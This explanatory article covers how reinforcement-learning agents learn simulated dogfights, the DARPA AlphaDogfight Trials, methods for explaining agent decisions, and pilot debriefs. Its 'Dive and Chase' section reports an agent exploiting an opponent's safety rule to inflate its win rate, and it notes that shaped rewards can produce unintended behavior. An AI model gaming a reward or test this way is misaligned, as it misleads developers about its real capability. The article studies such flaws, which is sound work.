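# Human-AI teaming in air combat: pilot feedback, after-action review and whether explanations help the AI learn

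## How an AI agent learns to dogfight, and where a pilot can step in

Human-AI teaming in air combat aims to have fighter pilots and AI programs work together in the same fight. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) envisions an AI agent, the program that flies the simulated or real aircraft, handling tactical tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot on board supervises several aircraft and thinks about the larger battle (*AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020).

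The agent learns mostly by flying many simulated fights, while a training program adjusts it to win more of them. Pilots can also replay a fight, ask why the agent acted as it did, and get its training changed. Researchers in Xi'an, China, reported a large gain from explanations. Their agent reached a near-perfect win rate after 20,000 simulated fights, while one trained without explanations reached 90% after 50,000. To judge where such a gain could come from, it helps to know what an agent learns from without explanations.

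### The geometry of a dogfight

A dogfight takes place within visual range, close enough for the pilots to see each other's aircraft. Fights beyond visual range, with radar and long-range missiles, are a different problem, though the same learning methods apply. Guns point forward, so each pilot tries to point the nose at the opponent while staying away from the opponent's nose. The best place to do both is behind the opponent's tail, in an area fighter pilots call the control zone. Pope, Ide and colleagues built an agent for Lockheed Martin, and their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), describes the zone as a cone roughly 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. A pilot who stays there keeps the advantage whatever the opponent does. Getting there is hard because an attacker who arrives too fast flies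 past the opponent and becomes the target.

The simulator in which that agent trained contains no bullets. An aircraft does damage whenever its opponent lies inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees across, that extends from its nose between 500 and 3,000 feet. At a distance of *d* feet the damage per second is (3000 − *d*)/2500, which comes to 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000. An aircraft loses when its health runs out or when it drops below 1,000 feet. If neither happens within 300 seconds, the round is a draw. (A round is one simulated fight from start to finish; researchers usually write "episode".)

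### Learning by trial and error

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Many times a second, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a typical state for a dogfight: position, speed, acceleration, heading, distance to the opponent, and two angles that measure how far the opponent is off the agent's nose and how far the agent is off the opponent's tail. In the Lockheed Martin work, each action sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The agent picks one 50 times a second, so a round that lasts the full 300 seconds contains 15,000 decisions.

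After each action the simulator returns a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights so that the policy collects as much reward as possible. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a reward count for less the further off it is.

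Since the consequences of an action often arrive much later, many methods also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward still lies ahead. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the update rule of Q-learning, a classic method in which Q(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*. Write *r* for the reward that the agent has just received and *V* for the estimated value of the best action open to it in its new situation. The rule then has two steps:

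$$\delta = r + \gamma V - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The quantity δ is the reward the agent just received, plus the future reward it now expects, minus what it expected a moment ago. The estimate then changes by a small fraction, α, of δ. Suppose the agent overshoots its opponent. Its new position, with the opponent behind it, has a low value, so δ is negative and the estimated value of the action that led there falls. Over many rounds, this drop in value spreads back one decision at a time, from the hit that ended the fight to the burst of speed that caused it. Lockheed Martin's agent used a related method called actor-critic, with one network for the policy (the actor) and another for the values (the critic). It also received a bonus for varied behavior so that it kept exploring.

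The update that trains such an agent works on numbers, so it can't use a pilot's reasons directly. Whatever the pilot wants to teach must first become a reward, a new starting position, a different opponent or something else the update can use.

The agent also needs opponents, and in self-play these are earlier copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the Coliseum, a self-play training arena that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built. The newest agent fights stored older versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once its win ratio reaches a set threshold, a frozen copy joins the store and the next version starts training. Lockheed Martin combined self-play with thirty other opponents, starting with easy scripted ones and later picking more of those the agent had trouble beating.

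Progress is usually reported as a win rate, the share of rounds the agent wins, which means little unless the opponent is named. One late version of the Lockheed Martin agent won 58 of 100 rounds against one sparring partner and only 38 of 100 against another. Even the 38% is misleading by itself, because the agent lost just 26 of those rounds and drew the rest. A figure like "90% after 50,000 rounds" describes one agent against particular opponents in a particular simulator.

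### Why win-or-lose rewards teach slowly

The most obvious reward depends only on the result. The agent gains points for a win, loses points for a loss and gets nothing during the round. Researchers call this a sparse reward. A dense reward also adds points during the round. The table compares the two for one lost round, using invented numbers.

| Time | What happens | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
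|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | The agent turns in behind its opponent | 0 | +2 |
| 45 s | It holds the opponent in front of its nose | 0 | +3 |
| 70 s | It comes in too fast and overshoots | 0 | −4 |
| 90 s | It turns hard and escapes for a while | 0 | +1 |
| 110 s | The opponent shoots it down | −10 | −10 |
| Total | | −10 | −8 |

Under the sparse reward, the good turn at 20 seconds and the blunder at 70 seconds get the same score, and the agent has to judge some 5,500 decisions from a single −10 at the end. Discounting makes this harder. Pope and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so at 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away keeps about 61% of its weight and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. An untrained agent will also rarely hold an opponent inside a 2-degree cone by accident, and Pope and colleagues warn that it might never receive any reward and so never learn the task.

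Designers therefore add dense rewards, a practice called reward shaping. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), on fights beyond visual range, uses a typical recipe: +1000 for victory and −1000 for defeat, a running score for angle and distance, and a penalty while a missile is incoming, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Lockheed Martin's dogfighter earned points for aiming at the opponent from behind, closing in from behind and getting into gun range. It lost points for letting the opponent do the same, flying too low and getting so close that it would overshoot. Fighter pilots helped design these rewards and penalties, and this is the earliest stage at which a pilot can step in, before the agent has flown.

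A dense reward, however, reflects its developer's view of how to win, which can be wrong. DeMay and colleagues caution that shaping often encourages unintended behavior, and that it limits how good the agent can get because the developer has already specified part of the solution. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, for drones, the sparse reward made exploration very inefficient, while the hand-made dense reward often led to greedy, suboptimal flying. In air combat, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat*, note that dense and sparse rewards can favor different behavior, which hinders learning. *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* also reports that combining them harmed the policy. For example, an agent that earns points for every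 second it spends behind its opponent has some reason to stay there instead of shooting.

The cleanest measurement of how much reward shaping speeds up learning comes from a strategy game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four training runs that used a shaped reward with four that used a sparse one, based on win or loss alone. After 24 hours the shaped runs led by 150 points on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, which corresponds to an expected score of about 70%. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63%, and the best sparse run had passed two of the shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play, with only the sparse reward, and reached superhuman strength. Shaping also helped an earlier agent for the same game, which won 71.9% of games against a version trained without it. In the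 2026 runs, however, the advantage shrank as training went on. The same could happen with any other kind of guidance, including explanations, so a gap at 20,000 rounds may be gone at two million.

Lockheed Martin's results allow a rough comparison of the same sort. One version, whose top-level reward depended only on gun hits given and taken, won 91 more rounds than it lost in 300 test rounds. The next two versions, whose rewards also included terms for aim and low flying, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The starting positions in training had also changed, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

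Developers can work around sparse rewards without changing the reward itself. APL's developers preferred a curriculum, in which the agent masters an easy version of the task and then moves step by step toward the real one. Lockheed Martin started some training rounds with one aircraft already in the other's sights, and multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten so that the shooting would last longer and give the agent more experience of it.

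### The AlphaDogfight Trials

These methods competed publicly in August 2020, in the finals of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA had launched the trials in September 2019 to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat at all, and had picked eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin. APL ran the simulator and supplied practice opponents. Early on, the agents kept flying into the ground, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and one of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day. The finals were held online because of the pandemic. The agents fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the best four played a knockout tournament to decide which would face a human pilot.

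Lockheed Martin's entry was a hierarchy of three specialist policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One specialist maneuvered into the control zone. The other two were shooters, an aggressive one that sought close, damaging shots and a conservative one that gave more priority to holding a scoring position. The developers trained the specialists separately for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The shooters' reward did not depend on the angle off the opponent's tail, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on.

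Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, instead let reinforcement learning handle everything from the controls to the tactics, its vice president of research told Host in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. Aviation Today (2020) reported that one of Heron's engineers said in a live question-and-answer session that the agent made only about 10 decisions a second, while most rivals seemed to make 50. He thought this helped because an agent with fewer chances to correct its aim needs a sure shot before it commits. Heron beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4.

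It then beat the human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Most of the fights ended at the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other, with an accurate burst of gunfire from the front. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so Heron's design was not the only one that could produce this result.

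The conditions favored the agents, which had perfect information about both aircraft, free of the sensor noise that pilots always face in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that Air Force training rules forbid a pilot to pass within 500 feet of the other aircraft and restrict the angles for gun shots. Banger had built his habits on those rules, while the agent's training had not included them. He began by following them, then adapted as he tried to work out the agent's methods. He survived longer in each round but never hit the agent.

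*AI Versus Ace*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, puts the agent's training at 4 billion dogfights, "equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience". These figures are inconsistent, because twelve years is about 380 million seconds and each fight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. Heron's agent made a decision every tenth of a second, so the 4 billion is most likely a count of decisions. In that case, the agent fought about 1.3 million dogfights if every one ran the full 300 seconds, and several times that if most ended early.

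The slip distorts comparisons between systems. In *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights*, Chen compared "more than 4 billion rounds" for Heron with 800,000 simulations for a team in Sichuan, and the article credits the Sichuan system with learning 5,000 times faster. If both totals were for fights, the ratio would probably be closer to 2 or 20. Pope and colleagues mention tens of thousands of engagements in a single training run. Training totals in this field are hard to compare unless it is clear what each team counted.

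DARPA's follow-on program moved from simulators to aircraft, and the Secretary of the Air Force later rode in an F-16 flown by an AI, Johns Hopkins APL reported.

### What "black box" means

Gorton and colleagues note that in a neural network the rationale for the actions is implicit, which is what people mean when they call such an agent a black box. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but the weights would mean nothing to a pilot, and there are many of them. Each of Lockheed Martin's specialists had 12,288 units in its hidden layer. "Black-box training" refers more narrowly to training on reward alone, with no explanation of the agent's decisions used at any stage.

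*基于可解释性强化学习的空战机动决策方法*, a paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues on explainable reinforcement learning for air combat maneuvers, names three shortcomings of black-box agents: their strategies are difficult to explain, their intentions are difficult to understand and their decisions are difficult to trust. Fixing one can leave the others unsolved, though people often treat them as the same problem.

A strategy is a pattern over many fights that a squadron could write down and teach. Pilots can sometimes identify an agent's strategy without any special tool. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that fighter pilots recognized, from their own training, cooperative tactics that the agents had developed. Banger seems to have picked up something of Heron's strategy in five short rounds. But pilots most easily recognize tactics they already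 use, and they most need explanations for unfamiliar ones.

An agent's intention is what it is trying to do at a given moment. If its aircraft rolls left and climbs, it could be lining up a shot, dodging one, or trading speed for height. A human wingman needs to know which immediately, and a good general description of the agent's style isn't enough to tell them. Lockheed Martin's design happens to offer a partial answer, since a log of the selector's choices shows which specialist was flying at each moment, though not why the selector chose it.

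Trust is harder still, because a pilot might understand both the agent's strategy and its intention and still have good grounds to doubt its decision. When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes grew until a win became a loss. Even the clearest explanation of the agent's tactics would not have warned a pilot about this. The developers dealt with the problem by cutting off the extra decimals in training.

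### Where the pilot comes in

Even in 2020, developers had people review how their agents flew. At Lockheed Martin, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of the specialist policies, and the team kept reshaping the reward functions in response. Heron held post-mission debriefs with a subcontractor to find faults in its agent's flying, according to Host. APL modeled its fight viewer on the tools that Nellis Air Force Base and Naval Air Station Fallon use to debrief human pilots. But reviewers could see only what the aircraft did and had to guess why.

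With an explanation added, the process becomes a loop of six steps:

1. **Fight.** The agent flies one or more rounds.
2. **Explanation.** Software produces an account of why the agent acted as it did.
3. **Review.** A pilot goes through the fight with that account at hand and decides what went wrong.
4. **Correction.** The pilot's judgment takes a form that training can use, such as a new reward term or a preferred action.
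5. **Retraining.** The agent's weights change.
6. **New test.** The agent fights again, ideally against opponents that would expose a new fault as well as the old one.

Explanations can go in either direction in this loop. The agent can explain to the pilot why it acted, and *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a system of this kind. The pilot can also explain to the agent why an action was good or bad, for example "you closed too fast to stay behind him". Both are called "explanation", which causes a lot of confusion, because we can infer little about one kind from evidence about the other. An excellent account of the agent's reasons may teach the pilot a lot without changing the agent, and the pilot's reasons may improve training even when the agent has explained nothing.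 Interactive explanation combines the two. The pilot examines the agent's explanation and responds with a correction, which changes the next round of training.

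## How an air combat agent's decisions are explained

When a pilot asks why the agent rolled left, several answers can be true at once. The roll may have offered a better firing position, the opponent's closing speed may have triggered it, or it may have been the first half of an escape. Each kind of answer needs different software. Most methods for explaining an agent's decisions come from outside aviation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. The methods that air combat researchers have tried differ mainly in whether they draw the explanation from the agent's rewards, its inputs, its flight path or the structure of its policy.

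### Splitting an action's value into named parts

An agent trained by Q-learning gives every available action a value, Q(*s*, *a*), and picks the action with the highest. That number alone can't tell a pilot what the agent stands to gain. Reward decomposition splits it into named parts:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Each part, $Q_i$, is the future reward the agent expects from one source, such as aiming well or staying behind the opponent. The split is possible because designers usually build a dense reward by adding together a term for each source, and a separate network can learn to predict each term.

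Suppose the agent is behind its opponent and closing too fast. It can keep its nose on the target, or it can fly a high yo-yo, a climb that trades speed for height to avoid overshooting.

| Part of the value | Press on | High yo-yo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at the opponent | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Position behind the opponent | 1 | 6 | +5 |
| Distance to the opponent | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | +1 |

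The agent picks the yo-yo because its score of 9 is higher than the alternative's 8. The pilot can see that the agent accepted somewhat worse aim and range for a much better position, and a pilot who disagrees can tell which score to dispute.

The parts only add up if they all describe the same future. After each step, the training program finds the action *a*\* with the highest total in the new situation *s*′, and updates every part using that one action:

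$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)$$

If each part were instead calculated using the next action that is best for that part alone, the aim part might be based on a left turn and the distance part on speeding up straight ahead. The total would then correspond to a flight that no aircraft could make.

Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, applied the method to a dogfighting agent and presented two cases of using it to evaluate and debug the agent. In their 2024 follow-up, the agent fights in a two-dimensional simulation and has nine actions, which combine changes of speed and heading. Aim and position behind the opponent each make up 40% of its reward, and distance makes up the remaining 20%. A display shows these three parts of the reward for every action.

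In one snapshot, the opponent was in front of the agent and within firing range, but the agent slowed down and turned right. The display gave the reason as better aim and a better position. This was accurate, but the display also showed that the agent expected nearly as good a result from every other action, including one that the researchers thought would put it in front of the opponent's guns. The expected values also jumped from moment to moment, which made them hard to follow during a fight.

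The researchers therefore averaged the parts over regions of the fight. They defined four regions by the two angles from the previous section, the opponent's angle off the agent's nose and the agent's angle off the opponent's tail. In the defensive region, for example, both angles exceed 90 degrees. For each region, they calculated what share of the expected reward came from each part. Aim accounted for the largest share in the defensive region, where they suggest a human might care more about getting behind the opponent. The shares also differed between mirror-image regions, although swapping left and right should make no difference in a dogfight.

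To follow this up, they flew two mirror-image fights against a target that flew straight. In one, the agent turned left, sped up and closed in. In the other, it turned right and never closed the distance. Twenty seconds into the second fight, the distance part favored speeding up, but the position part favored slowing down and outweighed it. Anyone watching the flights would have noticed a problem, but the decomposition also showed where the conflict lay, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

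The method needs a reward with meaningful parts, so it doesn't work for an agent trained only on wins and losses. It also suits some learning algorithms better than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) distinguishes value-based algorithms, which derive the policy from estimated values, from policy-based ones, which adjust the policy directly. In an actor-critic agent such as Lockheed Martin's, a developer could split the critic's values, but the actor picks the actions and may not choose the one the critic rates highest. Even a perfect decomposition doesn't show what the agent was reacting to. It can show that the agent turned for a better position, but not whether the opponent's speed, height or heading prompted the turn.

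### Guessing the purpose from the flight path

A wingman who wants to know what another aircraft is up to watches how it flies. A dynamic Bayesian network does something similar with probabilities. It starts from a list of possible purposes, such as attack and escape, and updates the probability of each as new evidence comes in. If $b_t(i)$ is the probability of purpose *i* at time *t*, and $e_t$ is the maneuver just observed, then

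$$b_t(i)\;\propto\;P(e_t\mid i)\sum_j P(i\mid j)\,b_{t-1}(j)$$

The sum adjusts the previous belief for a possible change of purpose, and the first factor measures how well the new maneuver fits. "Dynamic" refers to this update from one moment to the next.

Suppose attack and escape start out equally likely, and an aircraft keeps its purpose from one step to the next 90% of the time. An escaping aircraft dives in 60% of steps and an attacking one in 20%. After one dive, the probability of escape is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. It falls to 70% at the next step because the purpose may have changed, and a second dive raises it to 87.5%. The pilot would see a line such as "escape, 88%".

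Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, use a dynamic Bayesian network to analyze a drone's intentions when it fights alongside a crewed aircraft, and to locate the key decisions in a stretch of flight. To put the flight path in a form the network can use, they list ten maneuvers by how speed, heading and height change. For example, a half loop and a split-S both reverse the aircraft's heading abruptly, but the aircraft gains height and loses speed in a half loop and does the opposite in a split-S. Yang and colleagues also use a dynamic Bayesian network to recognize the intention behind a maneuver.

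None of this requires access to the agent's policy, so the same kind of model can also be applied to enemy aircraft. *Cooperative tactical recognition of dual-aircraft formation under incomplete information* does this, inferring a pair's tactics from the roles of leader and wingman, the current situation and their maneuvers. It tunes the model's probabilities on data and uses a forecasting model to fill in measurements lost to radar limits and jamming. Using one kind of model for both friendly and enemy aircraft helps a pilot who has to interpret both. But without access to the policy, the model can only guess at the agent's purpose, and the agent could have picked the maneuver for a different reason. The model can also only choose from the purposes on its list, so an agent that has found a new tactic will get the label of the familiar purpose that its flight path most resembles.

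### Sharing out credit among the inputs

Shapley values do look at the policy. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Here the members are the agent's inputs, such as distance and angle, and the winnings are the policy's preference for the action it took. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the preference changes when each one arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

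$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *B* is the set of inputs that came before input *i*, and *v* is the strength of the preference when the policy has only those inputs.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent turns hard left with probability 0.9 when it knows both the distance and the angle to its opponent. The probability is 0.6 with the angle alone, 0.3 with the distance alone, and 0.2 with neither. The angle adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The distance adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A pilot would see them as two bars and conclude that the agent turned mostly because of the angle.

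A saliency map similarly shows how strongly each input affects a decision. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), an agent steers an aircraft around a no-fly zone toward a target, and the map shows that the distance to the target affects the agent's decisions more as the aircraft approaches.

Xiong and colleagues calculate Shapley values only at the key decisions identified by their Bayesian network. This is practical because twelve inputs allow 4,096 combinations for a single decision, and a debrief could not cover thousands of bar charts. Together, the two methods show the pilot the likely purpose of a maneuver and the inputs behind it.

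The researchers then check the ranking of inputs with an ablation, which means removing inputs and rerunning the simulation. They rebuilt the agent's set of inputs and report that its performance held up. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking chart, because a wrong ranking would probably have led them to remove an input the agent needed. Still, it mostly confirms which inputs the agent can do without. If developers retrain an agent after removing inputs, they are also testing a new agent, which may have learned to fly well by other means.

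Both the values and the ablation become less reliable when inputs overlap. In a two-dimensional fight, the angle off the nose, the angle off the tail and the difference between the two aircraft's headings are related, so a network can calculate any one of them from the other two. An ablation could then show no loss for an input that the agent had relied on. Hiding an input also usually means replacing it with a typical value. This can create situations that no real fight could produce, and the policy's outputs there may mean little.

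An agent's decisions are harder to explain when it flies in a team, since one aircraft may turn only because another is about to. SUPSI, the university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland, points out that a system controlling a whole fleet is harder to interpret. Its researchers Selmonaj and Antonucci, with colleagues (2025), review the explanation methods available for teams of agents in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* and adapt several of them to simulated air combat. They think the results could be useful for planning and for training military personnel. Shapley values carry over fairly naturally, because the members of the "team" can be actual aircraft. A reviewer could compare how often a formation wins with and without each aircraft's learned behavior to estimate how much each one contributed, though this wouldn't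 explain how the aircraft coordinated.

### Policies that a pilot can read

All these methods add an explanation to a policy that nobody can read. The alternative is to build a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions about the situation, with an action at the end of each path. One path might have the agent turn away if a missile is approaching, has switched on its own radar and is close. The path that led to a decision is an exact explanation of it.

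In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a neural agent trained by self-play with a decision tree in fights with radar and missiles. The tree uses 16 features that a pilot would recognize, such as whether the aircraft has locked its target and how far away the enemy missile is. Its maneuvers are just as easy to understand: fly at the enemy, fly at right angles to it on either side, guide a missile, or escape. Against an opponent that followed an expert's strategy, the neural agent won 88% of fights, drew 8% and lost 4%, while the tree won 86%, drew 5% and lost 9%.

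Using a readable tree barely reduced the agent's wins but more than doubled how often it was shot down, from 4% to 9%. If the percentages come from 100 fights each, that gap could easily be chance, and it would take many more fights to measure the difference reliably. The result also depends on the tree staying small. Saldiran's group notes that a tree deep enough to match a neural network's performance can grow too large to read. If the tree only explains a neural agent that does the flying, its paths are no longer exact explanations, because the two may choose different actions.

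Developers can also make part of the policy readable. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the fighter runs on a behavior tree, a handwritten hierarchy of checks and tasks. A learned policy replaces only the part that handles the engagement, while collision avoidance, reactions to threats, patrol, formation flight and the return to base remain handwritten. A pilot can therefore read how the aircraft behaves for most of a mission, but not during the engagement, when the pilot is most likely to want an explanation.

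In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024), a neural network picks one of eight maneuvers once a second, and ordinary control software flies it. The maneuvers are two kinds of tracking, straight flight, a climb, a somersault, a split-S, and high and low yo-yos. Most have names that pilots know, so a reviewer gets a short list of names instead of a stream of stick and throttle settings. The best of ten trained agents won 85.75% of 400 fights against a hand-written decision tree.

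A reviewer with a list of maneuvers must still work out the plan behind them. Han and colleagues did this themselves for two fights they had set up. In one, the agent repeatedly used low yo-yos to turn height into speed and gain angle with each pass, until it could hit its opponent. In the other, the agent flew a series of low yo-yos and split-S maneuvers for 110 seconds, and both aircraft steadily lost height. A safety rule made the opponent climb whenever it dropped below 1,000 meters. When it climbed, the agent moved in behind it and won. The researchers called this tactic "Dive and Chase".

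### Asking what would have happened otherwise

"Dive and Chase" is only an interpretation until somebody tests it. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how the outcome would have differed if one thing had been different, can do that. If the agent was exploiting the safety rule, it should do much worse against an opponent without that rule.

Han and colleagues ran such fights to test the agent's robustness. With the height rule switched off, the agent's win rate fell from 85.75% to between 53% and 56.5%, depending on which other rules the opponent kept, and its loss rate rose from about 9% to about 31%. Switching off the opponent's yo-yo rule barely changed the result, and switching off its escape rule alone lowered the win rate only to 70%, so the opponent's unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. An opponent without the height rule is also more likely to hit the ground,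 which should have helped the agent. These results support the interpretation well and show that the original win rate is a poor measure of the agent's general skill.

A pilot might ask two kinds of counterfactual question about a single decision. The first is what the agent would have done in a slightly different situation, such as with the opponent 500 feet further away. Software can answer this at once by giving the policy the altered inputs, although careless changes produce impossible situations. The second is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, such as by turning left. Answering this requires restarting the simulation from the moment of the turn, and the result depends on how the simulated opponent responds. A reward decomposition shows values for the actions the agent rejected without rerunning the simulation, but those values are the agent's own predictions,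 so they will be wrong for left turns if the agent misjudges them.

### Explanations in plain language

A pilot in a fight has little time to read bars and probabilities. *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025), from researchers in Nanjing, proposes short sentences instead. Its system takes in the position, speed and direction of both aircraft over five seconds, sampled ten times a second. One neural network condenses the data, and a second writes a sentence about it word by word, using the most relevant moments for each word. The sentences describe, for example, an aircraft turning right to look for an angle of attack or diving to shake off a pursuer.

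On test data, the system produced exactly the right sentence 96.84% of the time. The right answers came from an expert system, a program that labeled each five-second segment using the same flight data, so the score measures how well the neural networks copied that program. Neither the expert system nor the networks used the policy that flew the aircraft, so the sentence would have been the same if a human pilot, or an agent with quite different aims, had flown the same five seconds.

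The score may also be too high. Labeled data was scarce, so the researchers added copies of their segments, rotated or shifted in space. A version trained on the original segments alone got only 34.4% right. But the researchers appear to have split the 10,500 samples into training and test sets after making the copies. If so, versions of the same segment could have ended up in both sets, which would have made the test easier.

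The paper presents its explanatory sentences as a way to gain pilots' trust quickly. This could do harm because a fluent sentence sounds just as confident when it is false, and it hides the uncertainty that a probability or two nearly equal bars on a chart would show.

### Whether pilots have judged these explanations

Hardly any of this work has been shown to pilots. Saldiran's group, Han and colleagues, and the Nanjing researchers all displayed explanations and then interpreted or scored them without having pilots judge them. Xiong and colleagues aimed to help pilots understand a drone's decisions, but the test they report is a simulation.

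Gorton and colleagues describe a study in which 25 pilots said what they wanted from the AI agents they train against. The pilots considered predictable behavior essential for basic training. This finding is useful for designing agents, but it can't show whether a pilot would understand an agent from a bar chart.

The nearest evidence comes from people who aren't pilots. Saldiran's group, reviewing earlier experiments, reports that in simple board games, reward decomposition improved understanding and trust among people without AI expertise. Participants found it harder to use with moving video than with still images, which suggests it would work better in a debrief, where the pilot can pause, than in a dogfight. In another experiment, a different method improved understanding, but none of the explanations tested produced much trust.

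### Whether the explanation is true

Even high ratings from pilots would not show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the agent's decision. People can only judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, and one that matches a pilot's own habits will seem right even if the agent works quite differently.

Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the agent. The most common kind removes or disturbs whatever the explanation names as important and checks whether the agent's behavior changes, as in the ablation by Xiong and colleagues. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) uses such disturbances to find the critical decisions of agents in a team, and aims to measure and improve the fidelity of its explanations. Another kind uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Han and colleagues' fights without the height rule come close to this, but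 they changed the opponent to test robustness, not to check a prediction made in advance. A third kind could swap the agent for one with different aims and check whether the explanation changes. A method that uses only the flight path fails this test whenever the two agents fly the same way.

Reward decomposition has an advantage in a value-based agent because the parts add up to the number that decides the action. The explanation therefore accurately reflects how the agent compared its actions, though the agent's expectations about the fight may be wrong. In the mirror-image flights, the display correctly showed that the agent expected slowing down to improve its position, but that expectation was wrong. The explanation was useful even though the decision was bad. An explanation is more dangerous when it gives a good reason for a decision the agent made on other grounds, because the pilot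 then has no cause to look further.

"Dive and Chase" could easily produce a plausible but wrong explanation. The agent dives to draw its opponent down to the height at which the safety rule takes over. But given only five seconds from the middle of that long descent, when the opponent happens to be behind, the Bayesian network from the earlier example would favor escape as the explanation. A language system trained on labels like those from Nanjing would probably describe an aircraft diving to avoid pursuit. Most pilots would accept that, because diving is a sensible thing to do with an opponent on one's tail. A pilot who then taught the agent to escape earlier would be correcting a fault it didn't have, and the agent would still rely on a rule that the next opponent may not follow.

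## How people review an agent's fight afterwards

A pilot who watches all 110 seconds of "Dive and Chase" is harder to mislead than one who reads a single sentence about five seconds of it. How people review a fight partly determines what they get from an explanation, and armed forces have about 50 years of practice at such reviews.

### How soldiers and fighter pilots do it

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help units learn from training. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) describes it as a professional discussion in which soldiers work out for themselves what happened and how to improve. The group answers four questions: what they set out to do, what happened, why it happened and what they will do next time. Army guidelines recommend spending about half the time on the last question.

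Fighter squadrons review their flights in a debrief. A pilot writing for Fighter Sweep describes sessions of three or four hours, in which the whole flight watches each important moment on a screen, reconstructs what happened and looks for the cause of every mistake, however minor. For shorter debriefs, *How debriefs build better pilots*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA, recommends picking the two or three most important events. For each one, the pilots keep asking "why" until they reach the earliest contributing factor, or root cause. In *The Art of the Debrief, Part 2*, from the 131st Bomb Wing, the group lists possible factors, draws arrows to those that led to the error and erases the others. Next to each remaining factor, they write what would prevent a repeat.

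Military debriefs typically attribute an error to perception, decision-making or execution, as Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. Suppose a pilot overshot an opponent because he misjudged the opponent's speed and slowed down too late. That is an error of perception, and the lesson is to check the closing speed earlier. If he had judged the speed correctly and pressed on anyway, it would have been a decision error and would need a different lesson.

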